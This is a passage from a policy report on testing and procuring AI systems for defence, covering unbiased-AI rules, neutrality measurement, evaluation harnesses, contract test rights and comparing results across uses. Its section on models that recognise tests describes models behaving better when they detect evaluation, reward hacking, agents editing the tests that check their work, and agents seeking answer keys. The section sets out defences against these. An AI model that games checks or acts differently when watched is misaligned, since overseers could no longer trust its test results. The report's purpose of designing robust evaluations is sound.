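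Components may tailor the templates to the complexity and risk of each purchase. Tailoring makes sense for a small contract, but it could lead two programmes to ask the same vendor for different evidence and reach opposite decisions. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports a concern that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and deter smaller contractors.

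#### National security systems

The order directed OMB to make suitable exceptions for national security systems, which include systems for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces, but not routine office software. OMB exempted these systems from its requirements but encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable. It is unclear from public reports on the October templates how the department will treat them.

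The rules cover the headquarters' summariser when officers use it for catering contracts, but the exemption probably excludes it when they use it for operational orders, where a slanted summary could do far more harm. The runway detector is not a language model, so the rules do not automatically apply to it, and the same is probably true of the clinic's tool. OMB tells agencies to consider applying them to other kinds of AI.

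The defence secretary's AI strategy of January 2026 goes further than the memo. It bans models with DEI-related "ideological tuning", as Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports. It also gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying models, according to R Street's *Tech leader*. No such benchmarks appear to be public, so vendors can't yet tell what score they would need.

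### Measuring truth-seeking and neutrality

Truth-seeking is the easier of the two principles to measure, because many questions have known answers. Testers could ask 200 questions with settled answers and 200 on which the evidence is incomplete, then count correct answers on the settled questions and admissions of uncertainty on both sets. A model that hedged on 90% of the unsettled questions would look less honest if it also hedged on 80% of the settled ones, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either alone. OMB mentions a similar comparison between ambiguous and straightforward questions.

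Testers can also check whether a model gives factually consistent answers to people from different demographic groups. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) is a benchmark for this. Like metamorphic tests, it measures only whether the answers are consistent, not whether they are correct.

OMB's example of a neutrality test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. Suppose testers ask for the best case for and against 200 policies, and the model refuses only the conservative request in 14 pairs and only the liberal request in 4. A model with no lean would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 3% of the time. Writing the pairs is harder than doing this calculation, because both requests have to be equally extreme and people on different sides may disagree about whether they are.

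#### Asking both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, avoid having experts decide what is neutral. They ask people on each side of an issue whether they approve of an answer. These invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how their definition works:

| Answer | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the policy | 0.80 | 0.45 |
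| Gives each side's case | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The rule first removes any answer if another answer gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. This removes the refusal, even though both sides approve of it equally, because both prefer the answer that presents each side's case. From the remaining answers, the rule selects the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides, which is also the answer that presents both cases.

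The researchers collected ratings from 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, using 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts. On average, the default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from the liberal side. Grok's did not, though they leaned in different directions on different issues. When answers gave one paragraph to each side, the two sides' approval differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval of these answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that simply agreed with them. A buyer can therefore remove most of a model's default lean by instructing it to give each side a paragraph.

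However, both sides might like an answer that contains a flattering mistake, and where the facts favour one side, an accurate answer may please the other less. The researchers avoided this problem by choosing questions about values instead of facts. A department that copied the method would also need to keep the two kinds of question separate, or the two principles in the executive order would conflict in its test. The raters were all American, and a headquarters that works with allies might want raters from other countries.

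Stray and colleagues criticise AI companies for hiding the methods of their own neutrality tests and loosely defining terms such as "balance". M-26-04 lets agencies ask for the results of such tests, so two vendors could each submit a high score from a test of their own design, and a contracting officer would have no way to compare the scores.

#### What supporters and critics say

Supporters argue that the government should not pay for models that distort facts to serve a social agenda. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the executive order as a way to give Americans reliable and objective information. One example in the order is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and the American founders. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser at the time, described the aim as a contractual standard of truthfulness,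 according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

Critics doubt that officials will apply the standard neutrally. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that companies will have to conform to the administration's ideology. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that people can always contest what counts as political bias or truthfulness, so contracts become a way to discipline developers. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) cites a Stanford paper that calls true political neutrality in AI impossible. The technology executive quoted by R Street asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions.

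The supporters have a good case where there is a fact to check. A picture of a founder with the wrong face is an error on any political view, and a test can catch it. Testing is also useful even though perfect neutrality is impossible, because a department can still find that one model refuses conservative requests three times as often as liberal ones. The critics have a stronger case on enforcement. If a vendor can lose a contract over "ideological dogmas" and there is no published test, the decision depends largely on the judgment of the official who reads the output. Publishing the method and the pass mark before any vendor takes the test would partly answer that objection.

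The order lets vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing ideological judgements, for example by showing the system prompt. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that the rules treat the prompt as an optional document and assume that reading it is enough. But reading a prompt does not reliably show its effect. An instruction to be fair may change little, while a harmless-looking sentence may change a lot, as when Chupilkin's single line about alignment testing cut models' willingness to start a war. Testers should run the same questions with and without the vendor's prompt and compare the answers.

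How much of this testing a programme needs depends on the use. OMB notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The same is true of most of what a headquarters summarises, so its testers should spend more time checking whether summaries omit limits or alter estimates than testing for bias on abortion or gun control.

### The British principle

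The UK Ministry of Defence approaches bias by considering harm first. One of its ethical principles for AI is "bias and harm mitigation". The guidance page *Bias and Harm Mitigation* tells staff to ask questions such as who has a stake in a system, what counts as a harm, and what the worst result would be if the system did not work as intended. Its case studies cover recruitment to the armed forces and equal opportunity in teams of people and machines.

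This approach suits any type of AI, including the clinic's tool, the runway detector and language models. It also gives testers a reason to rank biases, since a gap that delays treatment deserves more attention than one that changes the tone of a letter. But it doesn't provide a formula, so one British clinic could aim for equal sensitivity and another for equal precision, and both could say they had followed the principle.

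The two countries' rules could lead to different decisions about the same product. Suppose a clinic replaced its tool with a language model that answered political questions even-handedly but missed more sick women than men. An American contracting officer who checked only the unbiased-AI clauses might find no violation, while a British team would have to consider what happens to the women the model missed.

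## Running the same tests on products from different vendors

The headquarters can now choose between several summarisers. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the US defence department added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil in August 2026, when the portal already offered Gemini. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that eight AI vendors are cleared for the most classified networks, up from one. If each of the eight released a new model every three months, a central team would have to test 32 models a year. The department also wants new models in use within 30 days, so the team could not keep up by typing questions into chat windows.

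### What an evaluation harness does

An evaluation harness is software that connects to a model, runs benchmarks under set conditions and records the results. For the summariser, a run could go like this:

1. A short piece of code, called an adapter, converts the harness's standard request into the form that the vendor's interface expects.
2. The harness records the model's version and settings, then sends a few practice documents to check the connection.
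3. It sends each test document with the same instructions and limits, and saves everything that comes back, including error messages.
4. A scorer marks the saved summaries without knowing which vendor's model wrote them.
5. The harness calculates the scores and margins of error and fills in the report.
6. A named official checks the report and signs it. A digital signature covering the report and the saved outputs lets a later buyer detect any change to either.

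The procedure for images is much the same. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Torchvision Object Detection Example* (2024), the tester "wraps" a public set of photographs, a detector and a scoring formula by giving each a standard connection, then measures how the detector performs on clean images. To try another vendor's detector, the tester replaces only the detector's wrapper. Testing every combination of five detectors, four datasets and three scoring formulas could take 60 separate scripts without standard connections, but it needs only 12 wrappers.

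A harness can also introduce errors. One vendor's detector may give a crater's location as the corners of a box, and another's as the box's centre and width. If an adapter mixes up the two formats, a good detector will score close to zero. That mistake is easy to spot, but smaller ones aren't. When two summarisers scored 85% and 88% on the same 400 documents, the difference was only 12 documents. If 12 of the second vendor's good summaries had timed out because its server was busy, a harness that marked timeouts as failures would have reported a tie.

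The harness should retry failed requests a fixed number of times and report technical failures separately from bad answers. It shouldn't discard technical failures, because a service that often times out would be a problem for the headquarters too. Before the real test, each vendor should run its adapter on the shared test set and confirm that the scores match its own.

### What "the same conditions" means

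Fixing a model's settings makes a result repeatable, but it doesn't make a comparison fair. Some limits that look equal on paper favour one vendor:

| Condition | How it can favour one vendor | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Staff wrote them while using one vendor's model | Use three wordings by people who have used none of the products |
| Tools | One model can search the internet | Give every model the tools that the office will have |
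| Time | One vendor's clock starts after the request leaves its queue | Measure from the user's request to the finished answer |
| Computing budget | One model takes more attempts or reasons for longer | Set a limit in money per task, and test at two or more limits |
| Safety filters | One vendor tests with its filters off | Test with the filters that the office will have |
| Version | One vendor supplies a model that buyers can't get yet | Test only versions on offer, all within the same few weeks |

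The computing budget probably causes the most trouble. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and vendors often limit or price their models by the token. But models from different vendors divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a limit of 10,000 tokens isn't the same budget for each. A limit in money is easier to compare, and it also matters to the buyer. Suppose two summarisers gave these results:

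| Spending per document | Summariser A | Summariser B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 80% acceptable | 71% acceptable |
| $0.50 | 83% acceptable | 90% acceptable |

Product A is better at the low price, and product B is better at the high price. A headquarters that summarises 20,000 documents a month would spend either $1,000 or $10,000. It might reasonably buy A to summarise catering contracts and B to summarise military orders.

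Testers should count safety-filter refusals separately. Military documents describe weapons, and a product with a filter built for the public may refuse to process them. Suppose one product refuses 20 of 400 documents and summarises 342 of the other 380 acceptably. Its vendor could report 90%, but an officer who needs all 400 would get acceptable summaries of 85.5%. A rival that accepts every document and summarises 348 acceptably scores 87%. The report should give the number of refusals as well as both percentages, because the first vendor may be able to adjust its filter for military customers. If it does, testers should repeat the test with the new filter.

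### Common settings or each vendor's best

Even with equal limits, testers have to decide whether to give every model the same instructions and settings or let each vendor choose its own.

Using the same settings for every product is cheap and easy to repeat, and it prevents a vendor from gaining an advantage by assigning more engineers to tune its product. But any choice of settings favours some products over others, because some models do better with long, detailed instructions and others with short ones. A product can lose because nobody set it up properly, and the department would then reject a model that might have served it well.

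Letting vendors choose their own set-up shows what each product can do. But the results also depend on how much effort each vendor makes. A large company can spend weeks adjusting the instructions it gives the model, which a small one may not have time to do. The highest-scoring set-up may be too slow or expensive for daily use. It may also suit the practice documents so closely that it works poorly on others.

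It's worth running both tests, since the gap between them is useful in itself:

| | Common settings | Vendor's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser A | 85% | 87% |
| Summariser B | 78% | 91% |

If headquarters can get B's vendor to install and maintain the set-up that scored 91%, it should probably buy B. A is safer if thirty offices will each write their own instructions, because it works well without much help.

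In the test with vendors' own settings, every vendor should get the same practice documents, number of days and spending limit per document. Each vendor should hand over its complete settings before testers open the independent test set, and should get one attempt. The vendor must also agree to supply that set-up at the price in its bid, so that the department doesn't choose a product based on a version it can't buy.

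The equivalent question for the runway detector is which computer to use. If the base has one type of laptop in its vehicles, both detectors should run on that laptop. A vendor may also show its detector on faster hardware, but the comparison should then include the price of that hardware.

### Mystic Depot

The US government has asked industry for a harness of this kind. On 11 March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, published a solicitation called Mystic Depot and gave companies 13 days to respond. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes the solicitation's two parts, a harness and a method for building government benchmarks.

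The harness has to work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection. The government wants to use it across many programmes, and the solicitation asks for:

- a standard connection to any model, software to run the tests, a scoring system and a reporting layer;
- automatic testing of new models as they arrive, and continuous monitoring afterwards;
- simulated network failures, under conditions that testers can reproduce;
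- automated attacks on the model;
- screens on which human experts can review the work.

The benchmark part covers unclassified, secret and top secret work. Vendors must show how they would resist gaming and keep the tests up to date. ExecutiveGov reports that vendors must also set baselines with open models and supply training materials, so government staff could presumably build later benchmarks themselves.

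#### Comparing people, AI and both together

The solicitation also covers whether people and AI together achieve more than either alone, which is hard to predict from their separate scores. Suppose engineers find 93% of craters and a detector finds 92%. If they miss craters independently, both will miss only about 0.6% of them (0.07 × 0.08), so together they could find more than 99%. But if the engineers stop searching once the detector has marked the map, the pair will find about 92%, slightly less than the engineers would find alone.

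To measure this, testers could prepare two sets of photographs, A and B, of equal difficulty. Twelve engineers would each search one set with the detector and the other without it. Half would start with the detector, and half of each group would use it on set A, so that neither practice nor an easier set would favour one way of working. The detector would also run alone on both sets. Testers should record time and workload as well as the craters found, because a base might accept a detector that didn't improve accuracy if it cut the engineers' search from fifteen minutes to five.

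#### No advantage for any vendor

The solicitation, which Peck quotes in Military Times, requires that the harness give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". Testers can check this by comparing each product's score inside the harness with its score outside it, using the same items and settings. If one vendor's product loses eight points inside the harness and the others lose none, its adapter is probably at fault. This comparison is more useful than checking whether products score equally, since some products really are better.

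An AI grader built on one vendor's model may also give that vendor an advantage, so officers should regrade a sample of every vendor's outputs. If a company that sells models wins the contract to build the harness, another team should test its models, because even an honest result would look suspicious to the losing bidders.

More than eight months after the deadline, no award under Mystic Depot appears to be public, though the government could have made one without announcing it. Meanwhile, parts of the department are buying their own test services. Striveworks announced in January 2026 that the US Army had chosen it to standardise the Army's testing of AI models, according to Intelligence Community News' *U.S. Army awards Striveworks SBIR Phase II*. The department could end up with several harnesses, each standard for its own users. That would do little harm if they all read the same benchmark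 files and produced reports in the same format, which the cross-functional team could require without choosing a single supplier.

### JATIC, the shared software that already exists

The CDAO already has a set of shared test tools, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), meant to reduce duplicated work. *CDAO JATIC*, a page by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes programmes building their own test software with few guarantees that it will work with anybody else's. Plenty of free tools exist, but *Technologies for Reliable AI Test and Evaluation*, by Hamilton, Botkin and colleagues, describes combining them as difficult. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation*, this is because many authors built the tools on different software, for different kinds of data and task.

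Lincoln Laboratory's MAITE library supplies the standard wrappers for datasets, models and scoring formulas. Kitware maintains two of the other tools. The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters images to imitate particular sensors and conditions, so two runway programmes using the same settings would get the same simulated changes. The Explainable AI Toolkit highlights the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. A tester might use it to discover that the detector had learned to look for the orange cones engineers put around craters.

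Both of Kitware's tools are open source, so a small vendor can run the same tests before it bids. This is an advantage over a harness that only the government can use, as long as the test photographs stay secret.

JATIC's main limitation is its scope. The CDAO's call to industry covered only image classification and object detection, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge*. In *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*, Bennet (2022) lists language processing, systems integration, human-machine evaluation and performance monitoring as "out-of-scope" issues. JATIC would suit the runway detector quite well, but it would not help test the summariser or measure whether engineers choose a safe strip.

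There is little evidence that programmes use JATIC. *JATIC Capability Demonstration* (Payne, 2024) shows how a junior test engineer and an experienced developer could use the tools on a public set of drone images. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page offers JATIC to programmes as a resource. Kitware received a further $2.2 million for one year, partly to help move the tools into operational settings, which suggests that few programmes were using them in such settings at the time. No programme seems to have said publicly that a JATIC result decided a purchase. The tools could still be useful, but the central team should try them on two or three real purchases before making them compulsory.

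### What testers can learn with different kinds of access

A harness can test only what the vendor lets it reach. Many useful tests need nothing more than the ordinary interface through which a user sends a request and gets an answer:

| Access | What testers can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Measure errors, repeat runs, change conditions, compare groups, try simple attacks | Whether the vendor has changed the model; whether it trained on the test |
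| Interface with confidence scores and logs | Also check calibration, and see which tools an agent used | Most of the reasons for an error |
| The model's weights, on government computers | Also freeze the version, keep secret test data inside the department, and try stronger attacks | Gaps and errors in the training data |
| Training data and development records | Also look for missing conditions, bad labels and leaked test items | How the finished system will work in the field |

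Testing through the interface is enough to choose between two tools for summarising catering contracts, but it is less satisfactory when testers have to judge how well a result will hold in new conditions. The Department of Defense advises its testers to check whether a model makes decisions for the right reasons as well as whether the outcomes are acceptable. That may require diagnostic instruments inside the system, which the vendor will supply only if the contract requires them. The instruments also take up space and use power, so the programme has to decide early whether to keep them in the fielded product.

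Development records can reduce the amount of testing. If the vendor kept the detector's scores from every earlier version, testers could see that its performance on wet concrete had swung by 15 points between updates. They would then test the detector heavily on wet concrete and expect its performance there to change again after the next update.

Vendors have good reasons to protect this information, particularly when synthetic data cost them a lot to produce. The guidebook suggests inviting bids with different levels of sharing. For example, a vendor might ask $4 million for the runway detector, or $4.5 million with access to its training data. If testers estimate that working without the data would add three months and $800,000 of testing, access is worth the extra $500,000. If access would save only $100,000, the department should test through the interface instead.

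The White House budget office's memo on unbiased AI says agencies should generally not demand model weights. But Congress asks intelligence agencies to promote the sharing of models and weights with each other where practical, including ones they bought (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")*). An agency can share purchased weights only if its contract allows it.

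### Rights to put in the contract

If a contract doesn't include the right to test a product, the agency may find it hard to get that right later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) needed a tool to help communities plan for disasters, and it used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. This limited the AI terms FEMA could add, and officials told GAO that they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

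GAO's April 2026 audit examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. In Maven, the defence department's project for finding possible targets in imagery, the initial contracts lacked clear requirements because speed was the priority. Officials then couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliveries. They have since added metrics and performance requirements to follow-on contracts. Officials also awarded fairly small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases, an approach other programmes could copy.

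At least four rights belong in every contract:

| Right | What the contract should allow | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The department, or a tester it hires, can test before and after the award, including with attacks | The vendor's licence forbids the test, or the vendor charges extra for it |
| Logs | The department gets inputs, outputs, versions, settings and tool use | Nobody can work out why a score fell |
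| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 30 days' warning and keeps the old version running meanwhile | The report describes a product that is no longer on sale |
| Publication inside government | Any agency can see the method and the result for every item | A second air base pays to repeat the first one's tests |

A vendor's notice of changes should cover filters, standing instructions and hosting as well as the model. If the old and new versions are both available for a period, testers can run them on the same items and decide whether a full retest is necessary. Vendors need an exception for urgent security fixes, but should still give notice on the same day.

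Publication rights are easy to overlook because the first buyer doesn't need them. FEMA had a tool that assessed storm damage in aerial images, but officials couldn't share its outputs with federal and state partners because they hadn't obtained the necessary data rights when they awarded the contract. A defence programme could make the same mistake with test results, and a central comparison would then lack results from any vendor that objected to sharing them.

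Writing these terms separately for every purchase would be slow. Maven officials wanted more training on the clauses even after a two-day meeting on data rights. Congress has told the intelligence community to develop model contract terms that should address data rights and encourage competition, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The terms are not mandatory, and in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025) doubts that agencies will insist on them. Toh still thinks they will help, because an agency with better rights can more easily leave a vendor that underperforms.

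The CDAO could negotiate test rights once for every model on GenAI.mil. A vendor that might refuse a single clinic is less likely to refuse a customer with millions of users. The office would have to check that the agreements the department actually uses include those rights. In July 2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, and agreements of this type generally fall outside the federal purchasing rules. They leave more room for negotiation, but they don't automatically include standard clauses.

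Demanding every right in every purchase would drive away small firms and delay simple tools. The four rights in the table should apply at all test levels, but the department can usually limit demands for training data and internal diagnostics to level 3 tests, or to cases where testers can explain how they would use them.

#### The British approach to documents

The UK's Defence AI Centre has published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* that explains how to follow the ministry's directive, JSP 936. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary, the handbook includes templates for model cards, data cards and system cards. A system card records the risks and setting of the whole system, so it can cover the drone's radio link, which a model card might omit. The handbook also sets out what evidence teams should collect at each stage and where they should refer problems.

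This should help suppliers, who can prepare the same documents for several British customers. American vendors would benefit from something similar, and the two countries could agree on common headings. But a card contains only the supplier's own findings. The ministry still needs a contractual right to rerun the test, and a tester who hasn't seen the supplier's results.

### When to accept somebody else's results

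A department that accepted no outside evidence would waste a lot of work. Section 1533 requires procedures for reusing other agencies' assessments, but the U.S. Congress left the cross-functional team to set the conditions for reuse and didn't mention results from vendors or allied governments. The team can cover those results under its general power to include other elements.

A reasonable rule would accept an outside result for a particular core test if all these conditions hold:

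- the tester used the version and settings that the department will use;
- the test measured the same property, under conditions that include the department's;
- the department can see the method, the saved outputs and the score for each item;
- the tester lists every run, including failed ones;
- somebody independent of the vendor ran the test, or the department has checked a sample.

The list of runs shows whether a vendor has reported only the best of several attempts. The sample of marks to check can be small. If at least 5% of a vendor's marks are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including a wrong one, by the same calculation that gave 59 craters. Testers should check marks by rescoring the saved outputs rather than running the model again, since a language model may produce a different summary that deserves a different mark.

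A vendor's reports of poor performance need less checking than its reports of good performance. The base can believe the runway detector's vendor if it says the detector fails in snow, but testers should check a claim of 95% recall in rain.

Government bodies produce several kinds of evidence about AI models, which a buyer can easily confuse. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, part of the defence department, accredits AI models that analyse images and maps. It has accredited two models, including one from another intelligence agency, and uses a standard model card, according to MeriTalk. In Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*, the agency's director describes the scheme as an evaluation of a programme's development and test procedures. Accreditation is therefore a good reason to trust the programme's figures, but it doesn't show that the model is better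 than a rival or that it will succeed at a particular task, such as finding craters.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, works with agencies and companies on security evaluations of commercial AI and develops methods for others to use. If it found that one of the models on GenAI.mil was easy to hijack, the department should act on the finding without repeating the whole test. The department would still have to test a model with its own documents, tools and users even if the center found no serious weakness. The General Services Administration, which runs a similar hub for civilian agencies, repeats a set of performance tests to see whether new model versions justify their higher prices. The CDAO could use those results to decide which updates to test first.

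Intelligence agencies may become another source of test results. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, Congress has also ordered risk-based testing standards for public models that intelligence agencies run on classified systems. If both sets of standards used the same report format, an agency's result for a commercial model could save a secret programme weeks of work.

Results can also be lost because nobody writes them down. FEMA staff noticed that their damage tool struggled to tell different types of home apart, and they expected trouble with images from new regions. They told the vendor but kept no record, so another office using the same contract would have had to discover the problem itself.

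### Models that recognise the test

Relying on any of this evidence means assuming that a product behaves the same way in a test as at work. Chupilkin's experiment gives reason to doubt this, because one sentence about testing made models much less likely to start a war. Removing that sentence may not solve the problem, since a model could also detect a test from invented place names, unusually tidy documents or hundreds of similar requests in a row.

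Testers can reduce the difference by sending documents from recent office work through the office's normal software at the normal pace. They can also run the same documents twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. If the model omits limits from 2% of the orders with the signs and 7% of those without, its official score is too good. Officers should also grade a random sample of summaries from daily use. A lower score might only mean that real documents are harder, so testers should add some of those documents to the next test before they blame the model.

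Vendors can recognise tests too. If every request from the test team comes from one account, a vendor could give that account a faster server or a better model. The team should use ordinary accounts for at least some runs.

A model can also raise its score without doing the task properly. The guidebook calls this reward hacking when it happens in training, and compares it to an office that rewards staff for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work. Similarly, an agent being tested on repairing a program might change the test that checks the repair, if it has permission to edit that file.

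An agent with an internet connection or a channel to other agents could also search for the answer key or the scoring rules. Testers therefore need to check that the agent is isolated before the test begins, rather than rely on a description of the set-up.

To verify that a defence harness isolates the agents, a security team should work from the agent's own account before each test and try to reach the internet, the other agents, the scoring program and the answer key. The team should repeat these checks after any change to the harness, because one new connection can undo the isolation. The scorer should run on a separate machine that can read the agent's finished work but accepts no commands from the agent. Staff should watch the network during the test and be able to stop every agent at once.

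Isolation makes a test less realistic, since an agent that books transport or orders spare parts needs services to connect to. Testers can build imitation services inside the closed network and give every vendor the same ones. If an agent reaches the answer key, its score is void, even if it would have passed without it. The testers should close the route the agent used and run every vendor's product again, because other agents may have found the same route without leaving an obvious trace.

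## Comparing results across different uses

Suppose an official has sound test results for all three purchases. The summariser keeps 98.5% of the limits in orders, the runway detector finds 92% of the damage, and the clinic's tool finds 90% of the patients who need an appointment. It would be easy to conclude that the summariser is the best of the three, but these are percentages of different things. What the official should do with them depends on the decision at hand:

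| Question | Who usually asks it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two products is better for one use? | A buyer | Both products' results on the same items under equal conditions, weighted by how often the buyer will meet each condition |
| Is each of two systems good enough for its own use? | The officials who approve them | Each system's results against its own threshold, with its real equipment and users |
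| Where does the department's greatest risk lie? | Senior leaders and Congress | How often people use each system, how often it errs, how many errors nobody catches, and how much harm those errors do |

One score isn't enough to choose between systems, approve one and judge its risk. A test with easy documents might overstate two summarisers by 20 points each and still rank them correctly, which is all a buyer needs to choose between them. But an official who relied on the same test to approve the winner could approve a bad system. Even an accurate score is a poor measure of risk, because the number of errors also depends on how often a tool is used. A tool that is right 99% of the time makes 10,000 errors in a million uses, while one that is right 80% of the time makes ten in 50 uses.

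### How a total can favour the wrong vendor

Comparing two products for one use looks like the easiest of these tasks, but it can still go badly wrong. Suppose two vendors each test a damage detector on 1,000 images:

| | Clear images | Degraded images | All images | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 90% of 900 | 60% of 100 | 87% | 75% |
| Vendor B | 94% of 100 | 68% of 900 | 70.6% | 81% |

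A's detector was right on 810 + 60 = 870 images and B's on 94 + 612 = 706. B's detector did better on both kinds of image, and A's scored 16 points higher overall only because it was tested on easier images.

With the dry and wet concrete, each vendor was better on one surface, so the right choice depended on the weather. Here B is the right choice in any weather. If a share *w* of a base's images are clear, B leads by 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) points, which is always between 4 and 8.

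The base should still be a little cautious. A's 60% comes from only 100 images, so the 95% margin of error on the 8-point gap is about 10 points. The margin on the 4-point gap is about 5. With an equal mix, B is probably better, but its 6-point lead is only slightly larger than the 5.6-point margin. Running both detectors on the same images would give a firmer answer.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives the best-known case, admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university accepted 44% of men and 35% of women, but most of the departments in the comparison accepted women at a higher rate than men. More women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Weighting each department by its total number of applicants gives women the higher acceptance rate.

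Overall results can also hide harm in language models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether making a model fairer on one attribute made it less fair on others. The overall results showed no such effect, but on ambiguous questions the models had become significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

Splitting the results can also be dishonest. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) describes how somebody who dislikes a result can search for a split that reverses it, then invent a reason for the groups. A losing vendor with 1,000 images could try splitting them by hour, camera, altitude and month until its product came out ahead. The use profile should therefore define the groups before the test and base them on something the product can't influence. Image quality is a suitable basis, but the detector's own confidence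 isn't, because each detector's output would then determine which images counted as easy.

### Ways to put unlike systems side by side

The runway detector and the clinic's tool will never share a test set, so a department that wants to see them together has to convert their results into something comparable. This table does so in four ways, with invented figures:

| | Runway detector | Clinic's tool | Summariser, for orders |
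|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 92% of damage found | 90% of patients found | 98.5% of limits kept |
| Threshold | 90% | 85% | 99% |
| **Pass or fail** | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| **Margin above threshold** | +2 points | +5 points | −0.5 points |
| People's score at present | 93% | 75% | 97% |
| **Gain over people** | −1 point | +15 points | +1.5 points |
| **Expected cost of errors per year** | $3 million | $200,000 | $1 million |

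The summariser has the highest score and is the only one to fail, although it does better than the officers who write summaries now. The detector passes, but it does slightly worse than the engineers and has the highest expected cost.

A fifth way is a structured argument that links claims about each system to evidence. Each method relies on an assumption that somebody can exploit:

| Method | Main assumption | Typical abuse |
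|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Every threshold marks the point where errors become unacceptable | A programme lowers its threshold after seeing the result |
| Margin above threshold | A point is worth the same in every use | A vendor lobbies for a low threshold, then advertises a large margin |
| Gain over people | Testers gave people the same cases under the same pressure | Testers compare the tool with tired or untrained staff |
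| Expected cost | Officials can estimate every kind of harm on one scale | Somebody adjusts the least certain estimate until a favoured system looks safe |
| Structured argument | A reviewer has the time and authority to reject it | A programme writes it after the decision and leaves out bad results |

#### Passes and margins

A score just above its threshold is weak evidence of a pass. If the detector's 92% came from 200 craters, the margin of error would be about 3.8 points, and the true figure could easily be below the 90% threshold. A strict rule would require the score minus its margin of error to be above 90%, which would take just over 700 craters at the same score.

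Comparing results by their distance from the threshold in points is also misleading when thresholds differ. The summariser is only half a point short of its threshold, but it omits 1.5 limits per 100 when it is allowed to omit one, which is 50% too many. The clinic's tool is allowed to miss 15 patients in 100 and misses 10. Dividing actual errors by permitted errors gives ratios that are easier to compare than points: 0.8 for the detector, 0.67 for the clinic's tool and 1.5 for the summariser.

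#### Gain over people

The UK Ministry of Defence lets teams argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces, for example in route planning. This comparison suits the clinic, where the tool finds 15 more patients in every 100 than the current process. But a large gain may only mean that the current process is poor, so the comparison shouldn't replace the threshold.

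#### Expected cost

For each system, the expected cost of errors is

cases per year × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × average harm.

Suppose the air base expects 100 craters a year. The detector misses 8, engineers driving along the strip catch 7 of those, and the remaining one costs $3 million on average, allowing for the chance that no aircraft hits it. The clinic's tool misses 20 patients, doctors catch half, and the other 10 cost $20,000 each. The summariser omits 75 of 5,000 limits, officers catch 50 of those, and the other 25 cost $40,000 each.

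The last figure is the hardest to defend. If an uncaught omission costs $400,000 on average, the summariser's total rises to $10 million and it becomes the department's greatest risk. Officials should report a low and a high estimate for each system, and first investigate the figures that could change the ranking. They should also list the worst credible error beside the cost, because an average can make a rare disaster look like a modest annual expense. Some officials will reasonably refuse to put a price on a death, and they can report expected deaths and money separately.

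Expected cost is the only one of these methods that accounts for how much people use a system, so a department deciding where to send its few testers needs at least a rough estimate of it.

### Arguments that link claims to evidence

None of those figures covers everything an approving official needs to know. In the assurance case that Kapusta and colleagues propose, a programme divides its overall claim about the system into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the runway detector, the smaller claims might be:

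| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector finds any crater that could damage an aircraft | Results for large craters in each condition |
| The map shows each crater within a metre of its true position | A trial with the real drone and map software |
| Engineers notice when the detector is struggling | A night trial with badly degraded images |
| Somebody will notice if performance falls in service | A monitoring plan, with a named person who checks the results |

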